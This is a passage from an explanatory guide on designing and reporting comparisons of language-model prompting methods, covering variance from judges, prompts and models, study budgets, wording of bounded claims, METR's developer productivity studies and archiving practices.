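The largest sources of variance differ between benchmarks, so Messing recommends a small pilot study first. On a set of safety questions, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, reduced the standard error by 49%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions in the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%.

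The MMLU figure depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded one prompt that did not ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

If researchers leave a factor out, a larger sample can make them more confident in a wrong answer. In one simulation, Messing drew samples from the scores that three judges, each using five prompts, had given to pairs of chatbot answers. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt captured the average over all judges and prompts reasonably well at 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time at 2,000 pairs. Messing also reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Models varied in how well they suited a harness, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published intervals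 separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models in the ranking, but none remained separate once the intervals included this variation.

### Objections to treating models as a sample

Researchers don't choose models at random. Most choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to run, and Lin used the 11 that were already on a workstation. The intervals therefore describe models chosen in a similar way, and whether they apply to other models is a matter of judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem by limiting their claims to the models they tested. For example, if a company uses only eight models and the researchers test all eight, they can treat the set of models as fixed.

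Models are also related to one another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and points out that many are modified copies of a few base models, so counting them as independent exaggerates precision. Suppose that, of the variance of 17.5 between models in the planning example, 12 comes from differences between families and 5.5 from differences within them. Six models from two families then contribute 12/2 + 5.5/6 = 6.9 to the variance of the average, about as much as two and a half independent models would.

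Separate developers may still train on much of the same public text, or train one model on another's outputs (*distillation*). The effective number of models could then be smaller than the number of families, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell by how much. Repeating the analysis while leaving out one developer at a time is a partial check. When Lin did this, models still accounted for 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as participants.

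Generalising to future models is harder, because they may be stronger than every model in the sample. In the study of mathematical proofs of software, a system of specialised agents had effects of +24, +20, +6 and −6 points on the four weaker models, an average of +11. On the strongest model tested, the effect was −13. A prediction interval from the first four would have run from about −55 to 77 points, which includes −13 but is too wide to be useful for a decision. The decline in the effect as model ability increased was a much better guide to the result on the strongest model. Researchers should therefore include models of very different ability and look for a trend, though a trend can also stop or reverse.

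Pooling can hide real differences, such as the effect of −2 points on one model in the five-model example. Chance affects both that figure and the average of 6, so someone who uses that model should not rely on either alone. *Partial pooling* combines them according to how much of the observed variance is real, here 17.5/42.5 = 41%. The estimate for that model becomes 6 + 0.41 × (−8), or about 3 points, and the estimate for the model with a 15-point effect becomes about 10. This assumes that the models are otherwise comparable. If one model fails for an identifiable reason, such as calls that the parser can't read, researchers should report it separately instead of pulling it towards the average.

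### Minimum designs for three budgets

The designs below assume the same variation as the planning example and count one paired task as one run of each method:

| Budget | Minimum design | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Small: 200 paired tasks | 120 tasks on one model and 40 on each of two models from other families, all in one interface | A claim about the first model in that interface, and a warning if the method fails badly on the others |
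| Medium: 600 paired tasks | Six models from six families, with 100 different tasks each, half in each of two equivalent interfaces | A claim about the average effect on similar models, if the measured effect exceeds about 7 points |
| Large: 2,400 paired tasks, plus a later repeat | 12 models from as many families as possible, with 200 different tasks each, spread over four interfaces | A claim about the average effect if it exceeds about 4 points, and a prediction for a new model to within about 10 points |

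With the small budget, the estimated effect for each of the two extra models has a standard error of about 9 points, so a small negative estimate for one of them is only weak evidence of a real negative effect. Dividing the 200 tasks equally among three models would leave too few tasks per model to detect a 15-point effect reliably.

The medium design's two interfaces allow a check on whether the effect differs between them, but they are too few to represent interfaces in general. If models respond similarly to the change, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points between the effects in the two interfaces. If the effect depends strongly on the interface, they should report it separately for each.

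Even the large design estimates the variation between interfaces only roughly, because with four interfaces the true standard deviation could be nearly four times the estimate. The figures of 4 and 10 points do not include this variation. For the later repeat, the researchers should rerun some of the tasks after about six months, on the same model versions where still available and on their successors. This would show whether the effect lasted six months. Any claim about later models would need another test when those models appear.

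## How should a finding about relative effectiveness be worded?

Few researchers can test twelve models and four interfaces, so most have to limit their claims to what a smaller study can support. Many state those limits only near the end of the paper. The researchers in the 40-task example could title their paper "Planning First Improves Tool Use in Language Models" and admit in the limitations section that they tested one model on tasks they wrote themselves. People who read only the title or abstract would take the finding as a general rule, which the study cannot support.

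### How readers understand general statements

"Planning first improves tool use" is a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". It could refer to all models, most of them or a few. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how broadly different readers interpret such statements. They collected 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medical articles and wrote three versions of each: a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), one in the past tense, and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

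The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form, and rated on five-point scales how broadly each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use or share it. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Generics came across as the broadest. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower for breadth and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points narrower and biomedical researchers nearly half a point narrower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader and DeepSeek 0.53 broader. Researchers who write a generic for their colleagues may therefore expect a narrower reading than the public will give it. People who rely on a chatbot's summary may get an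 even broader claim, since earlier work cited by Peters and colleagues found that models often replace qualified claims with generics.

Changing "improves" to "improved" would probably not solve the problem. Laypeople interpreted past-tense statements only somewhat more narrowly than generics, while the psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than the laypeople's. Participants saw conclusions about people and medical treatments without any context, so readers may interpret claims about language models differently. Still, naming the model in the sentence seems safer than relying on the verb's tense.

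### The parts of a bounded claim

A bounded claim gives readers enough detail to tell whether their own case falls within it:

| Part | In the 40-task example |
|---|---|
| Methods | A written plan before the first function call, compared with no plan |
| Model | One version, with its full identifier and provider |
| Dates | The week of the test |
| Tasks and their origin | 40 calendar and messaging tasks, written by the researchers |
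| Tool schema and harness | One provider's function-calling format, in one harness |
| Effect | 15 percentage points, 95% interval −3 to 33 |
| Where the authors expect it to hold, and why | Nothing yet, because the effect itself is uncertain |

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every primary research article state which populations its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. They were writing for psychologists and meant populations of people, situations and stimuli. For a comparison of methods, the statement would instead cover models, tasks and interfaces.

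The glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)* by FORRT, a project for teaching open research practices, adds that readers should assume that any condition such a statement omits does not affect whether the effect replicates. If the researchers don't mention the harness's retry rule, they implicitly claim that planning would have the same effect under another rule.

Suppose that in the five-model study, most failures without a plan were calls made in the wrong order, and three wordings of the planning instruction gave similar results. The researchers could write:

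> We expect planning to help similar models on tasks that need several dependent calls, because most failures without a plan came from calls made in the wrong order. We do not expect it to help models that already plan before acting. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, so the exact wording should not matter. We used one tool schema and do not know whether the effect depends on it.

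Other people can test the first three sentences, and the fourth identifies an open question. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2018) argue in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* that it is often impossible to settle afterwards whether a new study was a direct replication. With this statement, a failure to replicate with a fourth wording would count against the researchers' finding, but a failure on a model that already plans would not. Without it, the researchers could wait for the new result before deciding which differences mattered. According to the blog post *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, authors sometimes seem to remember such conditions only when a replication fails.

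### The 40-task result in three versions

The overclaim is short and easy to remember:

> Planning before acting improves tool use in language models.

Adding the model's name would make this narrower but still wrong, because the interval includes zero. The data support this version:

> In the week of 5 October 2026, we tested Model M on 40 calendar and messaging tasks that we wrote, using the provider's function-calling format. The model passed 28 tasks when we asked it to plan first and 22 when we did not, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 33). The difference is too uncertain to show that planning helps Model M, and we did not test other models.

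A suitable title would be "Planning before tool use: a 40-task pilot with Model M", with the model's full identifier in place of "Model M" in a real paper.

Researchers can also hedge until nothing is left:

> Planning may affect the performance of some language models in some tool-use settings, although results could vary and more research is needed.

The researchers could have written the first version before running a single task, and no result could contradict it. One participant in Peters and colleagues' study made the same objection to "might", saying that a conclusion with that word "doesn't need any study at all". The second version makes no general claim either, but it contains a result that others can check and combine with their own.

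In the example with five models, the researchers could write:

> Asking for a plan first raised the pass rate by an average of 6 percentage points across the five models we tested (95% interval 2 to 10). But estimates for individual models ranged from −2 to +15 points, and the effect on a similar model could plausibly be from −10 to +22 points.

"Planning helps models like these on average" would still be too strong, since the interval for that wider average runs from −2 to 14 points. According to Lin, more ambitious claims need more evidence.

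### A claim with a date in its title

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a claim tied to a date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published it in July 2025. The study compared working with and without AI tools rather than two ways of using a model, but the problem of wording is the same. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When it was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

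Developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI (interval 2% to 39%), although they believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The paper's title gives the date of the tools and the kind of developer. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects, and that future models might speed up these developers on the same work.

METR (2025) explains that it considered emphasising the developers' overestimates instead of the slowdown. That result was statistically stronger and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. But METR was confident that the slowdown was real, and playing it down would have meant relying on its own beliefs about AI. It expected people to share the main chart without the paper, so it put as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle. Many readers of its earlier study, on how long a task AI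 can complete, had applied the result to all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a program can score.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these estimates alongside the original one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
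|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speedup, but neither interval excludes zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR thinks developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

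In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made them faster by a median factor of three and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR warns that such estimates can be badly wrong, since developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. The survey is therefore not a reliable replacement for the 19% slowdown. The 2025 title is still accurate because it covers only early-2025 AI. A title such as "AI Slows Down Developers" would probably have become misleading within a year.

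### Claims that a method does not work

Negative findings also depend on the model and the date. On a test of prime numbers, an instruction to think step by step helped the March 2023 version of GPT-4 but not the June version. A researcher who tested only the June version could have reported that the instruction made no difference to that version on that test, but not that the method does not work in general.

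A finding about relative effectiveness depends partly on how well the researchers carried out the method. METR's first paper notes that better prompting or a better harness might have produced a speedup even with the same models and developers. A finding that planning did not help should therefore specify the planning prompt and how much effort went into improving it.

The interval for the 40-task comparison still includes a benefit of 33 points, so the non-significant result is not evidence that planning has no effect. To claim that planning makes no practical difference, the researchers would have to choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the interval excludes effects of that size or larger. Suppose they choose 5 points in either direction and use a 90% interval, as is usual for an equivalence test. If the two methods have the same true pass rate but disagree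 on 35% of tasks, the researchers would need about 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of excluding effects that large. If the interval does exclude them, they could write that planning changed Model M's pass rate by less than 5 points on tasks of this kind. Planning could still have a large benefit on another model.

### What to record and archive

A carefully worded claim is of limited use if nobody can check it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied research materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

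The guidelines, which 22 researchers developed together and last revised in June 2026, distinguish requirements from recommendations. These are the ones that matter most for a comparison of methods:

| Where | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| In the paper | Exact model or tool version, settings that the researchers chose, dates of the runs, a summary of the tools, example prompts | Reasons for choosing the model, how the researchers developed the prompts |
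| In published files | All prompts | Full tool schemas, configuration files, logs of responses and tool calls |

Baltes and colleagues also require researchers to state which prompts they used with which models, and recommend reporting default settings because providers can change them. OpenAI returns a "fingerprint" of its system with some responses. Researchers should save it because it can reveal a later change, but they can't use it to restore the old system.

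The logs should include each tool call with its arguments and result, in order, because a prompt shows only what the researchers asked the model to do. In the planning example, the logs would show whether the model wrote a plan under method A and followed it, and whether it sometimes planned under method B without being asked. Researchers who compare methods should also keep the score for every item and run, the scoring program, and the draft tasks they discarded.

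One drawback of a public archive is that its tasks may end up in a later model's training data. Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping some benchmark items private and adding a unique marker to the public ones, so that people can check whether a model was trained on them. The researchers could publish all 40 tasks with their logs and write new ones of the same kind for later tests.

Full reporting also takes time. Baltes and colleagues contrast their approach with guidelines from human–computer interaction, which ask for less detail on prompts that matter little to a paper's claims. But in a comparison of two prompting methods, the prompts are the treatment, so readers need them under either approach.

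### When to retest

Anyone who relies on a finding should retest it when they change the model version, provider, tools or harness. Retesting about once a year also makes sense, even if nothing has visibly changed, because providers sometimes alter a service without changing the model's name. A simple first step is to resend some of the original prompts and compare the answers with the archived ones. This can reveal a change in the service, but not whether the method still helps.

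To find out whether planning still helps, people need to run both methods again, with enough tasks to detect a loss that would matter. If planning is slow or expensive, even a finding that it no longer helps is valuable, because they can stop using it.

Delay can make a comparison harder to repeat. METR had trouble finding developers who would still work without AI. Similarly, researchers who compare methods may find that the provider has retired the old model. When a provider announces a retirement, researchers can run both methods on the old and new versions while both are available.

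### Are bounded claims harder to publish and use?

Researchers may worry that editors and readers will prefer a bolder paper. In the study of generics, past-tense conclusions scored 0.05 points higher than generics for credibility on the five-point scale, but participants were less likely to use or share them, also by 0.05 points. Hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower for credibility and 0.07 lower for impact. Among the participants who chose one way to report a finding, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% the generic. These results suggest that readers barely penalise caution, but the participants were not deciding what to publish. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay argue that constraints on generality would change publishing incentives if everyone adopted them. Until then, a careful paper may lose out to one with a catchier title, so reviewers need to ask all authors for the same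 restraint.

A finding should name the models tested instead of referring only to "language models", because a company that uses Model M needs to know whether the researchers tested it. Practitioners may find a list of conditions less useful than plain advice, but researchers can include the condition in the advice. If the logs support it, "try planning if your model often calls functions in the wrong order" is short, practical and limited to the right cases. METR tries to write the most accurate description it can at each length, from one sentence to the full paper.

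"Our results may not generalise to other models" is true of almost every study, so authors can paste it into any paper without thinking about their own. A useful limitation names a condition, predicts what would change and gives a reason, as in "we expect a smaller benefit on models that already plan before acting". Authors can also misuse limitations by listing so many that no failed replication could count against their finding. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for a reason for each limitation and checking that the title and abstract stay within the same limits.

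### Questions for a reader or reviewer

- Can you identify the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs?
- Would someone who read only the title and abstract know which models the researchers tested?
- Who wrote or selected the tasks, and did they already know which method they hoped would win?
- Did both methods have the same tool schema, the same harness and equal effort on their prompts?
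- What is the interval for the difference between the methods, and does it include effects too small to matter?
- If the claim covers untested models, how many models did the researchers test, and why should the others behave similarly?
- What result on another model would show that the claim is wrong?
- If the authors conclude that a method does not work, could their study have detected a useful benefit?
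- Which parts of the setup differ from yours, and can you run both methods on your own tasks before relying on the result?
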